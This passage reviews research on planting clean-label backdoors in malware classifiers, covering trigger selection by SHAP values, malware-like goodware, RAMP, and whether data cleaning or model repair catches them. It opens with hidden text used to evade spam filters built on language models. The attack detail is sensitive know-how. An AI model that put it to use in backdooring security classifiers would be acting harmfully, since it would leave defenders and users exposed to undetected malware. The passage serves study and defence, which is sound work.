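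Recent reports describe evasion instead. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) counts more than a million phishing messages since April 2026 that contain harmless text hidden from the reader. This is the old good-word attack, now also aimed at filters that use large language models. Text generators make it easy to give every message a different story. Barracuda, which sells mail security, doesn't say how many of these messages reached an inbox. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, an analyst who had seen dozens of similar cases in one week said, "We did not see it work". Hidden text may even make spam easier to detect for a filter that checks for it, since Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail.

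Some companies openly sell false feedback. In *Warm Up Your Gmail Account and Reach the Inbox*, Mailwarm offers to automatically open and answer a customer's messages and mark them as "non-spam", to build trust with Gmail's filters. WarmInbox, which Google's app store listed in November 2025, simulates opens, clicks and replies for the same purpose. Both services sell the kind of false signal that spammers once used hijacked accounts to produce, though their customers may be ordinary businesses and a sales page doesn't prove that the method works.

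## Planting a backdoor in a Windows malware detector with correctly labelled files

The dishonest supplier who backdoored a small business's spam filter could relabel spam as ham, but people who upload files to a threat feed can't change the labels, because antivirus products assign them. In a paper for the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, Severi and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an uploader could still plant a backdoor in a malware detector. Two of the four researchers worked on the paper while at FireEye, a security company that also sponsored the research, so its account of how vendors train classifiers probably reflects some inside knowledge.

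### Harmless files first, malware later

The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a particular value for each of a few features, and uploads harmless programs with those values. After a vendor trains its next classifier on these programs, the attacker gives malware the same values and releases it.

The uploaded programs have to be harmless. If the attacker uploaded malware with the trigger, antivirus products would probably recognise it, and the classifier would learn to associate the trigger with malware.

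This takes more work upfront than ordinary evasion, but one trigger can then disguise many different malware programs, and it may work against several vendors that use the same feed. Severi and colleagues trace the idea to James Newsome and colleagues, who in 2006 attacked a system that generated worm signatures. Their "red herring" attack put irrelevant features into worm samples so that the system would rely on them, and later copies of the worm left those features out. The attacker did not need to control any labels.

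### How a harmless pattern outweighs other evidence

Suppose a vendor has 300,000 goodware and 300,000 malware files. A certain version number appears in 30,000 of each, and a certain creation date in 15,000 of each, so neither value alone helps distinguish malware from goodware. But 4,000 goodware files have both values, and no malware files do. After adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the combination is 4,001 times as common in goodware. Taking the natural log gives it a weight of about 8.3 in favour of "harmless".

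Now suppose the other features of a piece of malware put the odds at 150 to 1 that it is malicious, which counts for about 5 towards "malicious". If the attacker gives this malware the same version number and date, the total is 3.3 towards "harmless", or odds of about 27 to 1.

A naive Bayes filter would miss this pattern because it scores each feature separately, but decision trees and neural networks can learn combinations. Nobody planted the pattern in this example, so it is a natural backdoor. If the attacker can't find a natural backdoor, they can pick a combination that no file has and upload 4,000 harmless programs that contain it, which produces the same counts.

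Real classifiers learn less from such files than one would expect from the counts. With the usual training penalty, the pull of one file on the classifier's score equals the gap between the file's label and the current prediction. If the classifier already gives a harmless program a 1% chance of being malicious, the pull is only 0.01. If the program looks suspicious and gets a 40% chance, the pull is 0.4. The classifier can predict the label of an ordinary poisoned file from the rest of its contents, so training gives the trigger little weight. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main difficulty of clean-label backdoors. An attacker can respond by using more files, files that look more suspicious, or a trigger that is easier to learn. Severi and colleagues concentrated on the trigger.

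### Measuring how much each feature matters

To choose a trigger, the attacker needs to know which features influence verdicts. Severi and colleagues used SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value measures how much one feature contributed to the verdict on one file. It comes from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members:

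$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *v(S)* is the file's expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in that expected score when feature *i* also becomes known. Weighting by the fraction averages this change over every order in which the features could become known.

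Suppose a classifier has two features and an average score of 0, and higher scores mean malware. Knowing only that a file has no digital signature raises the expected score by 1, and knowing only that it is very small raises it by 0.5. Knowing both raises it by 2.5, because small unsigned files are especially suspicious. The missing signature adds 1 if it becomes known first and 2 if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.5. The small size gets a value of 1 by the same method, and the two values add up to the full increase of 2.5.

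With 2,351 features, there are far too many combinations to try them all, so software uses shortcuts designed for trees or neural networks, or estimates the values by querying the classifier many times.

SHAP values describe single files, so Severi and colleagues summed them over the training data. A large negative sum meant that a feature mostly pointed to goodware. Summing the absolute values instead showed how much a feature mattered, whichever verdict it favoured.

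### Rare values or common combinations

The first strategy looks for places where the classifier has little evidence. The attacker takes the most influential features, ignoring signs, and chooses a value for each one separately. One version simply picks the rarest value found in the data. The other picks the value *v* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x:\,x_f = v} |\phi_f(x)|$$

where $c_v$ is the number of files that have the value and the sum adds up the sizes of its SHAP values in those files. Severi and colleagues describe this as a compromise between rare values and popular ones, but the arithmetic favours fairly rare values. If a value's average contribution per file is *m*, the expression becomes $1/c_v + m\,c_v$, which is smallest when $c_v = 1/\sqrt{m}$. For an average contribution of 0.01, the ideal value appears in only ten files.

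The second strategy imitates goodware. The attacker picks the feature that points most strongly to goodware, gives it a value that many harmless files share, and discards every file without that value. They repeat this on the remaining files until the trigger is long enough. Because each new value comes from files that already contain the earlier ones, the finished combination exists in real files. Severi and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of files that matched triggers of up to 32 features. When they chose values separately, no existing file matched once the trigger had three or four features.

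A common combination is therefore harder to notice in the training data, but other files also affect how the classifier learns to label it. If the combination is rare, the classifier learns about it almost entirely from the attacker's files.

### The EMBER data and the two classifiers

Severi and colleagues ran their Windows experiments on EMBER, a public dataset that Anderson and Roth (2018) describe. It has features from 1.1 million program files. Of these, 600,000 are labelled training files (half malicious, half harmless), 300,000 are unlabelled, and 200,000 are test files from the last two months of the collection.

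EMBER converts each file into 2,351 numbers. Most come from feature hashing, which compresses a long list into a fixed number of counters. For example, a program may call any of a huge number of Windows functions, and EMBER sorts their names into 1,024 counters, so unrelated functions can share one.

Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. They call the dataset relatively "easy" because it leaves out files that the products disagree about. For their later collection, Joyce and colleagues required only five detections to count a file as malicious.

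The two target classifiers were LightGBM, which adds up the results of 100 small decision trees, and a four-layer neural network. Before any attack, LightGBM wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless files and missed 1.7% of malware. The neural network did slightly better, at 0.7% and 1.1%.

### What 6,000 files did

In the first experiments, the attacker knew everything about the training data and the classifier and could change any feature. Severi and colleagues took malware that the clean classifier had caught, added the trigger, and measured the share that the poisoned classifier still caught. Without poisoning, that share is 100% by definition, because they ignored the trigger's effect on a clean classifier. The table gives averages over five runs. The 6,000 poisoned files make up 1% of the training data.

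| Classifier | Features in trigger | Poisoned files | Caught: rare values, weighted by SHAP | Caught: rarest values | Caught: common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 6,000 | 40.3% | 30.9% | 54.3% |
| Trees | 8 | 1,500 | 30.9% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| Trees | 8 | 6,000 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 23.7% |
| Trees | 16 | 1,500 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Network | 16 | 6,000 | 36.8% | 33.5% | 11.1% |
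| Network | 32 | 6,000 | 20.4% | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Network | 128 | 6,000 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The best trigger used eight of the 2,351 features and, with 1% of the training data poisoned, got more than 97% of the malware past the tree model. The model's accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%, and its false alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. A vendor that tested the new classifier only on ordinary files would have had no reason to hold it back.

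The attack on the network needed larger triggers, and adding more poisoned files did not always strengthen it. With a 16-feature trigger of SHAP-weighted rare values, the network detected 21% of triggered malware after training with 3,000 poisoned files, 37% with 6,000 and 54% with 12,000. Severi and colleagues note that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison for the network, but they don't explain why extra poison weakened this attack.

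The clean network also often classified harmless files as malicious once they had a trigger made of rare values. The poison therefore had to reverse a wrong association as well as create a new one. Such a trigger would also alert the vendor, because its current classifier would flag thousands of programs that antivirus products consider clean. Triggers made of common combinations of values changed the clean network's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3%.

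### How much of this is a natural backdoor

Common combinations come from clean data, so they may fool even an unpoisoned classifier. To test this, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the triggers in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* for a neural network trained on clean EMBER data and added them to malware the network had previously caught. The network still caught 43.9% of these files when the trigger was a common combination of four features, 25.8% with eight features and 19.3% with 16. Triggers made of rare values had no effect without poisoning.

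Severi and colleagues reduced detection to 11.1% with a 16-feature combination and 6,000 poisoned files. The networks and triggers differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that most of the backdoor's effect came from associations already present in past goodware, and that poisoning lowered detection by perhaps eight more percentage points. Measuring the drop from a 100% starting point hides this. Skylight used text from a game to exploit the same kind of association in Cylance's product.

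In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, poisoning weakened the 16-feature combination. After training with 300 poisoned files chosen for their similarity to malware, the network caught 30.1% of the malware carrying the combination, up from 19.3% without poisoning. An attacker who has found a strong natural backdoor may do better without poisoning the training data.

### What realism costs

A real attacker can't set all 2,351 numbers at will. Severi and colleagues first excluded the hashed features, leaving 35, because it is hard to set a shared counter to an exact value without changing others. They then cut the list to 17 by removing features that depend on one another, such as the total number of sections in a file, which rises whenever someone adds a section of any kind.

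They also limited the attacker's knowledge. An attacker without access to the target can train a surrogate model and calculate SHAP values from it. An attacker who can only submit files and see the classifier's output can estimate the values from many queries, which takes a lot of computing time. All figures below are for 1% poison.

| Limits on the attacker | Target | Triggered malware still caught |
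|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model, any 16 features | Trees | about 18% |
| 17 editable features, full knowledge, rare values | Trees | 56% to 59% |
| 17 editable features, full knowledge, common combination | Trees | 83% |
| 17 editable features, queries only | Trees | 45% |
| 17 editable features, surrogate model | Trees | 55% |
| 17 editable features, surrogate model | Network | 57% |
| 17 editable features, surrogate model, 20% of the data, common combination | Trees | about 89% |

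Missing knowledge hinders the attacker surprisingly little. When the attacker had only 20% of the training data but could still change any feature, the result differed by about four percentage points from the same attack with all the data. Restricting the attacker to editable features weakens the attack far more. The tree model caught almost none of the triggered malware when the attacker freely chose 16 features, but more than half when the attacker used 17 editable ones. Severi and colleagues say the restriction makes the attack "slightly" less effective, which understates the difference. Doubling the poison to 2% of the training data recovered most of the loss. The weakest attacker, in the last row, needed 4% poison to cut detection by about 40 points.

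Differences of ten points in this table may mean little. Severi and colleagues describe the attacker who can only send queries as slightly weaker than the one with full knowledge, yet the table shows a lower detection rate for the query-only attacker. The full-knowledge figures come from their tests of defences, and results probably vary a lot between runs.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found such variation in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They repeated the attack with 17 editable features and 1% poison on a later release of EMBER. Between 47% and 78% of triggered malware evaded detection, depending on the strategy, with standard deviations of 6 to 15 percentage points over three runs. On 64-bit Windows programs from Joyce and colleagues' newer collection, only 7% to 16% evaded detection, although the attack used 19 features. Utomo and colleagues don't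 establish why the attack was so much less effective on the newer data. The difference largely disappeared when they poisoned harmless files that resembled malware, a method that belongs with the later attacks.

### From numbers to working files

EMBER contains numerical features of programs rather than the programs themselves, so an experimenter can poison it by changing those numbers without checking whether a working program could have them. Severi and colleagues therefore built a tool that applies a trigger to real files, and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs.

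With the trigger for the tree model, the tool succeeded on 75 of the harmless programs. None of them looked malicious in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing what programs do when they run. Two commercial antivirus products also kept their verdicts on the harmless programs. These results matter because the attack fails if the altered files lose their "harmless" label.

Malware was harder to alter. After the change, 47 of the 100 malicious programs still behaved maliciously in the sandbox, compared with 93 before. Some of the others ran without doing harm, and the tool could not apply the trigger to the rest. Over 90% of the failures, for both harmless and malicious files, happened because the file was already larger than the size in the trigger.

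If the tree model missed 44% of triggered malware, and missed the working programs at the same rate, only about 21 of the original 100 would both work and evade detection. That is a rough estimate for randomly chosen malware, but an attacker can test programs in advance and release only those that work, or write new software to fit the trigger.

Changing a real file can also alter features outside the trigger. Tian and colleagues point out that adding sections changes the section count, the byte counts and the measures of randomness all at once. Changing only 17 numbers in a table leaves out these side effects. Xin and colleagues also warn that triggers designed as feature values may become weaker in executable files. Utomo and colleagues did not make working files, so their high success rates may also be lower in practice.

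In contrast, *Malware Classifier Backdoor Attacks and Defenses*, a student project by Slaymish at Victoria University of Wellington, reports success rates generally below 4% in 420 experiments with poisoned program files. It also found trees more resistant than neural networks. It is unclear from the project's summary whether the triggers came from SHAP values, so the results may show only that adding a simple, arbitrary pattern to some harmless files achieves very little, and they don't refute the attack by Severi and colleagues.

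### PDFs and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also attacked classifiers for two other kinds of file, using common combinations of 30 features. The PDF data came from the Contagio collection, which has 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, with 135 features each. The target was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 1.5% poison, the classifier detected an average of 21.09% of malicious PDFs containing the trigger.

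This test was more realistic in one respect, because the researchers edited the documents and then measured the features again, which captured the side effects of the edits. But the editing software had bugs, so they could poison only the documents it had changed correctly. Results also varied widely at low poison rates, probably because the collection is so small. At a rate of 1.5%, the attacker contributes at most 150 documents.

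The Android dataset, Drebin, has 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. It records the presence or absence of more than 545,000 features, most of which are absent from any given app. The target was a linear classifier. Severi and colleagues reduced the features to 991, trained a tree model on those as a surrogate, and used its SHAP values to choose the trigger. To avoid breaking the apps, they only added entries to the list of hardware and permissions that each app declares.

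With 2% poison, the classifier still caught 42.9% of triggered malware. *Poisoning static malware classification*, lecture slides by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, also reports that with 1% poison, about 40% of triggered Android malware and 75% of triggered PDFs went undetected.

The method worked on three file types and four kinds of classifier, but in each case the attacker knew which features the classifier used. Severi and colleagues list this as a limitation and argue that the structure of program files makes some features easy to guess.

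### Could an attacker supply one percent?

In EMBER, 1% is 6,000 files. For a commercial classifier trained on tens to hundreds of millions of files, it would be between a few hundred thousand and a few million. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes the largest public example, a collection of nearly 20 million files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, 1% of which would be about 200,000.

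A 1% poisoning rate is modest by the standards of poisoning research. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that most of the poisoning papers it reviewed let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data. That level of exposure was the least common among the practitioners it surveyed.

Uploading 200,000 files need not attract attention by itself. CrowdStrike (2022) reported collecting about 86 million new files a day, so 200,000 would be less than 0.25% of one day's intake. Getting them into the training data is harder. CrowdStrike selects its training examples from the files it collects, and its labelled collection grows by tens of millions in each training cycle. If it chose at random, an attacker who wanted 1% of the new examples would have to supply 1% of everything it collected, or about 860,000 files a day.

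Vendors don't choose training files at random, and their methods could help or hinder the attacker. A vendor short of unusual goodware might welcome strange harmless programs from a public feed. CrowdStrike also looks for files on a significant number of customers' machines, and programs that exist only in a feed would not qualify that way.

For their collection, Joyce and colleagues kept 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious 32-bit Windows programs each week. An attacker who wanted to contribute 1% of those 30,000 files would need 300 of them, all among the harmless ones. Because the researchers drew at random from the week's eligible files, the attacker would have to supply about 2% of the eligible harmless programs. The researchers also discarded near-duplicates from the same week, so small variations on one program would not have counted separately.

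It is also unclear whether an attacker would need to poison the same percentage of a much larger collection. Almost no clean files contain a rare trigger, so a fixed number of poisoned examples might be enough. But a classifier can learn only a limited number of rules, and a larger collection contains more patterns that it could learn instead of the trigger. Utomo and colleagues poisoned 1,200 of 120,000 files and got more malware past the detector than Severi and colleagues did with 6,000 of 600,000, which is also 1%. This is consistent with the percentage mattering, although the datasets differ and neither group tested a collection of commercial size.

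A skilled attacker may also need to poison less than 1% of the files. By choosing both triggers and harmless files more carefully, Tian and colleagues needed only 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the goodware, to get nearly all triggered malware past a neural network. The same share of 50 million harmless files would be 5,000, which is far easier to supply. However, they assumed that the attacker had full knowledge and could choose any features. Their attack was much weaker against tree-based models when they used a surrogate model and limited themselves to editable features.

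## Later malware backdoors, and whether cleaning the training data finds them

The backdoor that Severi and colleagues planted in 2021 let through any malware that carried the trigger, whoever wrote it. A malware author has little reason to protect competitors' programs, and a backdoor that works for everyone gives defenders more chances to notice it. Later researchers narrowed the backdoor to one author's malware. They also made each poisoned file more effective by choosing more carefully which goodware carried the trigger.

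### Backdoors for one author's malware

In 2020, Shapira and colleagues proposed instance poisoning, which protects individual malicious programs from detection. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the attacker finds the harmless programs whose features are closest to those of the malicious program and adds a random trigger to them. Once the classifier has trained on these, the attacker adds the same trigger to the malicious program. Detection of triggered malware fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison.

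Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, extended the protection to a whole family of malware. Programs by the same author tend to share code, and therefore features. The attack looks for a trigger that completes this shared pattern, like the last piece of a puzzle, so that a program passes as harmless only if it has both the pattern and the trigger. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

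$$\min_m \; \lambda_1\,\ell(T{+}m,\ \text{harmless}) + \lambda_2\,\ell(R{+}m,\ \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3\,\ell(B{+}m,\ \text{harmless}) + \lambda_4\,\|m\|_1$$

where *m* is the trigger, *T* the attacker's own malware, *R* everyone else's, *B* goodware, and ℓ the penalty for a verdict other than the one named. The last term keeps the trigger small. Yang and colleagues gave the first term five times the weight of the second, because an attacker can tolerate protecting some strangers' malware by accident. The search is circular, since the penalties depend on the poisoned classifier and the poisoned classifier depends on the trigger. They therefore adjusted the trigger, retrained a surrogate model on files that carried it, and repeated this for up to 200 rounds.

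They tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. They attacked a neural network by poisoning 0.1% of its training data, or about 100 harmless apps. Their attack success rate is the share of malware carrying the trigger that a clean classifier catches and the poisoned one misses. Across ten families, it ranged from 74% to 98% for the family that the attacker wanted to protect, and from 9% to 66% for all other malware. Performance on ordinary apps did not change.

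The 66% came from the Cussul family, whose typical features are also common in other malware, so it is hard to find a trigger for Cussul alone. Having old samples of a family does not help the defender much. When Yang and colleagues put about two-thirds of a family's apps into the training data, correctly labelled as malware, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time for all three families they tried.

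### Why scanners miss a selective backdoor

A company can scan a trained classifier for backdoors before using it. Yang and colleagues got their best results with a scanner called MNTD. It trains thousands of small classifiers, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two halves apart by their answers to a fixed set of test inputs. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored classifier as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

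MNTD scored 0.92 against the original attack by Severi and colleagues and 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor in the Android classifier, but between 0.52 and 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle. MNTD learns from backdoors that change the verdict on any malware. A selective backdoor changes few verdicts outside one malware family, so the classifier's outputs on the test inputs look much like those of a clean one.

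Another check, STRIP, tests one file at a time by mixing its features with those of many clean files and measuring how much the verdict varies. An ordinary trigger forces the same verdict whatever the file is mixed with. STRIP's AUC was 0.80 for the ordinary backdoor and below 0.5 for the selective one, perhaps because mixing also disrupts the family pattern that the trigger depends on.

Selectivity probably doesn't explain all of this. The Cussul trigger worked on two-thirds of other malware and still evaded MNTD. Poisoning rates also differed, with 4% in the test on Severi and colleagues' attack and 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle. For the ordinary Android backdoor, Yang and colleagues set the scanner to look for a trigger made of the features most typical of goodware, while for Jigsaw Puzzle it had to search for one that could use any of 10,000 features.

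Natural backdoors are also a problem for scanners. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that moves almost any item into a chosen class. The theory is that a planted backdoor lets an unusually small change do this. In clean Android classifiers, Neural Cleanse found sets of about 21 features that made more than 99% of items pass as harmless. It found similar sets of 20 to 28 features in poisoned classifiers, so it could not distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones.

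Yang and colleagues also designed triggers that an attacker could build into a real app, using pieces of code from harmless apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Each piece usually adds other features, which the researchers included in the trigger. The attack succeeded 79% to 93% of the time on the chosen family and 4% to 42% of the time on other malware, and MNTD still did no better than chance. They don't report testing whether the altered apps ran.

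They suggest that a defender could scan for a backdoor in one malware family at a time. An attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

### Triggers in the gaps between files

Jigsaw Puzzle puts its trigger into randomly chosen goodware, as the original attack did. Tian and colleagues needed so few poisoned files because they carefully chose both the trigger and the goodware.

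Tian and colleagues argue from the sparsity of malware feature values. A feature may take any value from 0 to 65,535, but real files use only a small fraction of those values. The classifier learns about the unused values almost entirely from the poisoned samples, as it did with the rare values in the original attack. They found that choosing a sparse region mattered far more than choosing features that indicate goodware.

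To select the goodware, they used a measure of how well a file fits its class:

$$p(z) = \frac{\left|\{\,j \in T : \alpha_j \ge \alpha_z\,\}\right|}{|T|}$$

Here *T* is a set of comparison files and α measures how badly a file fits among goodware. For example, α is high if a neural network gives the file a low probability of being harmless. If 5 of 1,000 comparison files fit at least as badly as the candidate, its *p* is 0.005. A harmless file with a low *p* resembles malware, so it changes the classifier more during training. Tian and colleagues also found that adding many badly chosen files could weaken an attack.

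They tested eight existing defences. Five were ineffective, and the others either made the classifier much worse or worked only on particular datasets. They propose compressing the features to remove the sparse regions. This made the classifier more robust and made some of the failed defences work.

### Goodware that resembles malware

To measure how much the choice of goodware matters, Utomo and colleagues kept the trigger features fixed and compared random goodware with goodware that resembles malware, using a selection method from Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (2025). At a 1% poison rate on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, a trigger made of rare values got 15.7% of malware past the classifier when random goodware carried it, and 99.1% when malware-like goodware did. As in Yang and colleagues' work, these figures count only malware that a clean classifier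 catches.

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 99% in both cases. The gap was smaller on the older EMBER data, from 77.7% to 97.9%, because random goodware already worked fairly well there. Utomo and colleagues assumed that enough malware-like goodware exists and that it keeps its "harmless" label after the attacker adds the trigger.

Xin and colleagues developed RAMP, a method that creates such goodware so the attacker does not have to find it. RAMP reverses the usual evasion attack, in which an attacker alters malware until a classifier gives it a low score. It alters harmless programs until the current classifier gives them a high score, then adds the trigger. The alterations go into parts of the file that should not affect how it runs. The attacker needs to see the classifier's scores but does not need to know its design.

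The altered programs had an average score of about 0.85, where 1 means certainly malicious. In standard training, each one initially has, on average, about 85 times as much influence on the classifier as a harmless program that scores 0.01. The alterations differ from file to file, so the trigger is the only thing all the poisoned files share. The classifier can therefore easily reduce its errors by associating the trigger with goodware.

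Xin and colleagues tested RAMP on two neural networks, MalConv and MalConvGCG, which read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of features. They fine-tuned each network, continuing its training on new files as a vendor might to keep up with concept drift. With 32,000 training files, a 1% poison rate is 320 files. The table gives the share of all triggered malware that the poisoned network classified as benign, including malware that a clean network would also have missed. The first row gives the average of five training runs with a random trigger. The second row is for a trigger from earlier research that an attacker optimises for its effect. The ranges cover two ways of placing the alterations.

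| Trigger | MalConv, trigger only | MalConv, with RAMP | MalConvGCG, trigger only | MalConvGCG, with RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 65% to 73% | 10% | 14% |
| Optimised | 10% | 89% to 96% | 65% | over 99% |

Xin and colleagues summarise the result for MalConv as over 90% at a 1% poison rate, but their averages for the random trigger are well below that. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Against MalConvGCG, RAMP barely helped the random trigger, but it made the optimised trigger, which was already quite strong, almost certain to work.

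Harmless programs that an attacker alters to look malicious could lose their "harmless" labels. To check, Xin and colleagues submitted 100 altered programs of each kind to VirusTotal. On average, about 0.5 antivirus products flagged each one, and only 1% of the programs reached five detections, the level at which Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious. Joyce and colleagues also discard files with between one and four detections, so their rules would presumably have excluded some of the poisoned programs. When Xin and colleagues started from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, 97% of the programs reached five detections and the attack failed.

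Unlike Utomo and colleagues, they altered real files, but they did not run them. They checked that software could still read the structure of 1,000 altered programs of each kind, and argued that the type of alteration made further tests unnecessary. This is weaker evidence about whether the programs still worked than the sandbox tests by Severi and colleagues, in which some malware stopped doing harm after similar alterations.

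### Searching the training data for poison

The obvious defence against a backdoor planted with a few hundred files is to find those files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three data sanitisation methods against their own attack, each based on a different idea of how poisoned files differ from clean ones.

- Isolation Forest looks for unusual files. It repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the files at a random value. A file that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier.
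- Spectral signatures look for a direction in which the poison separates from everything else. The method finds the direction *v* along which the files vary most, scores each file by its position along *v*, and removes those with the highest scores.
- Clustering looks for files that are too similar. Poisoned files all have the same trigger values, so they may form a tight group. Severi and colleagues used an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups without being told how many to expect.

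They used the attack with 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files among 300,000 harmless ones. The table shows what each method removed and how much triggered malware the tree model caught after retraining. The percentages of files are their counts divided by those totals.

| Trigger and method | Poison removed | Goodware removed | Triggered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values, no cleaning | – | – | 59% |
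| Rare values, Isolation Forest | 100% | 4% | 99% |
| Rare values, spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 71% |
| Rare values, clustering | 64% | 34% | 74% |
| Common combination, no cleaning | – | – | 83% |
| Common combination, Isolation Forest | 3% | 3% | 84% |
| Common combination, spectral signatures | 5% | 15% | 79% |
| Common combination, clustering | 27% | 38% | 84% |

Isolation Forest almost completely solved the problem of backdoors that use rare values. When the backdoor used a common combination of values, no method did better than deleting harmless files at random, and two did worse. Common combinations already occur in real goodware, so the poisoned files are not unusual and are not the only dense group. Reject On Negative Impact, the test from the SpamBayes experiments, would probably also miss these files because they don't change accuracy on ordinary files.

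Even the success against rare values depended on which features the methods examined. Severi and colleagues ran the methods on only the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knows that an attacker will use important ones. When they ran Isolation Forest on all the features, it found about 1% of the poison in the Windows data, none in the Android data and 12.5% in the PDFs.

The common combination was also the weakest trigger in these tests. In 2021 an attacker with editable features had to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one. Utomo and colleagues' results suggest that malware-like goodware largely removes the need to choose. The next table shows their results with such goodware, again at a 1% poison rate against a tree model. "Evades" is the share of triggered malware that gets past a classifier trained without cleaning, and "found" is the share of the poison that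 Isolation Forest detects.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018: evades | EMBER 2018: found | EMBER2024: evades | EMBER2024: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Rare values, weighted by SHAP | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Common combination | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| SHAP-weighted values that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

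On EMBER 2018, Isolation Forest found all of the poison made of rare values but none of the poison made of common combinations, which got 86.9% of malware past the classifier. The same combinations had worked only 46.9% of the time with random goodware. For the trigger in the last row, the attacker gives each feature a high but not extreme value, without using SHAP values or searching for combinations. This did nearly as well as the most elaborate choices.

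The 79.3% and 72.3% averages are shaky because both have standard deviations of more than 17 points over three runs. Utomo and colleagues' tables don't show how well each backdoor worked after the cleaning. The attack would presumably have failed where Isolation Forest found all the poison, but the remaining poison might have been enough where it found 29%.

The other two methods gave similar results. Surprisingly, spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison made of rare values, compared with 16% in Severi and colleagues' test, even though Utomo and colleagues removed only 2% of the files instead of 15%. They put all the features on a common scale first, which may account for some of the difference. Against the triggers in the last two rows, spectral signatures found less than 10% of the poison and clustering found 27% to 44%.

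### Building up from the largest group

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that starts cleaning from the files that look safest. It is designed for clean-label attacks, in which all the poison has to be among the files labelled harmless, and it works with tree-based models as well as neural networks.

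The defender picks a few important features (16 for Windows files) and uses them to sort the harmless files into clusters. An attacker can't supply most of the harmless files, so the largest cluster is probably clean. The defender trains a classifier on that cluster and all the malware, then measures its average loss on every other cluster. The defender accepts the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, since they most resemble the files already accepted, then retrains and repeats until 80% of the clusters have been accepted. The poisoned files should be in the remaining clusters, because a classifier that hasn't been trained on harmless files containing the trigger won't have learned to label such files harmless.

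The defender can discard the remaining clusters, or keep them and overwrite their most important features with values from accepted files. In tests on botnet traffic, discarding them cut attack success to between 0% and 6.5%, with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86% to 97%. Overwriting gave F1 scores of 91% to 95% with one type of model, but left attack success at up to 11%. In a third version, the defender discards only clusters whose penalty drops unusually sharply once the classifier has trained on them, which raised the F1 score by up to 11 points.

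Those drawbacks apply to network traffic and may differ for malware. Clusters with a high penalty also include unusual but unpoisoned goodware, which vendors need most for avoiding false alarms. Severi and colleagues found that the defence missed more poison when they generated the trigger to match normal traffic, although that attack was weaker to begin with.

### Repairing a classifier after training

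A company that buys a trained classifier, or no longer has the training data, can't clean the data, but it can try to repair the classifier. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method for neural networks that requires trusted files but no knowledge of the trigger.

The defender first trains a new network on the trusted files and forces the average and spread of its internal signals to match those of the suspect network, layer by layer. The parts of the new network that receive the largest corrections during this training are probably the ones that carry the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it further on the trusted files. In every second round, the update is

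$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m \odot \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, η is the step size, and *m* is −1 for the suspected parts and +1 for the rest. The suspected parts therefore move in the direction that makes errors worse, while the others learn as usual. Doing this in every round would damage ordinary performance too much.

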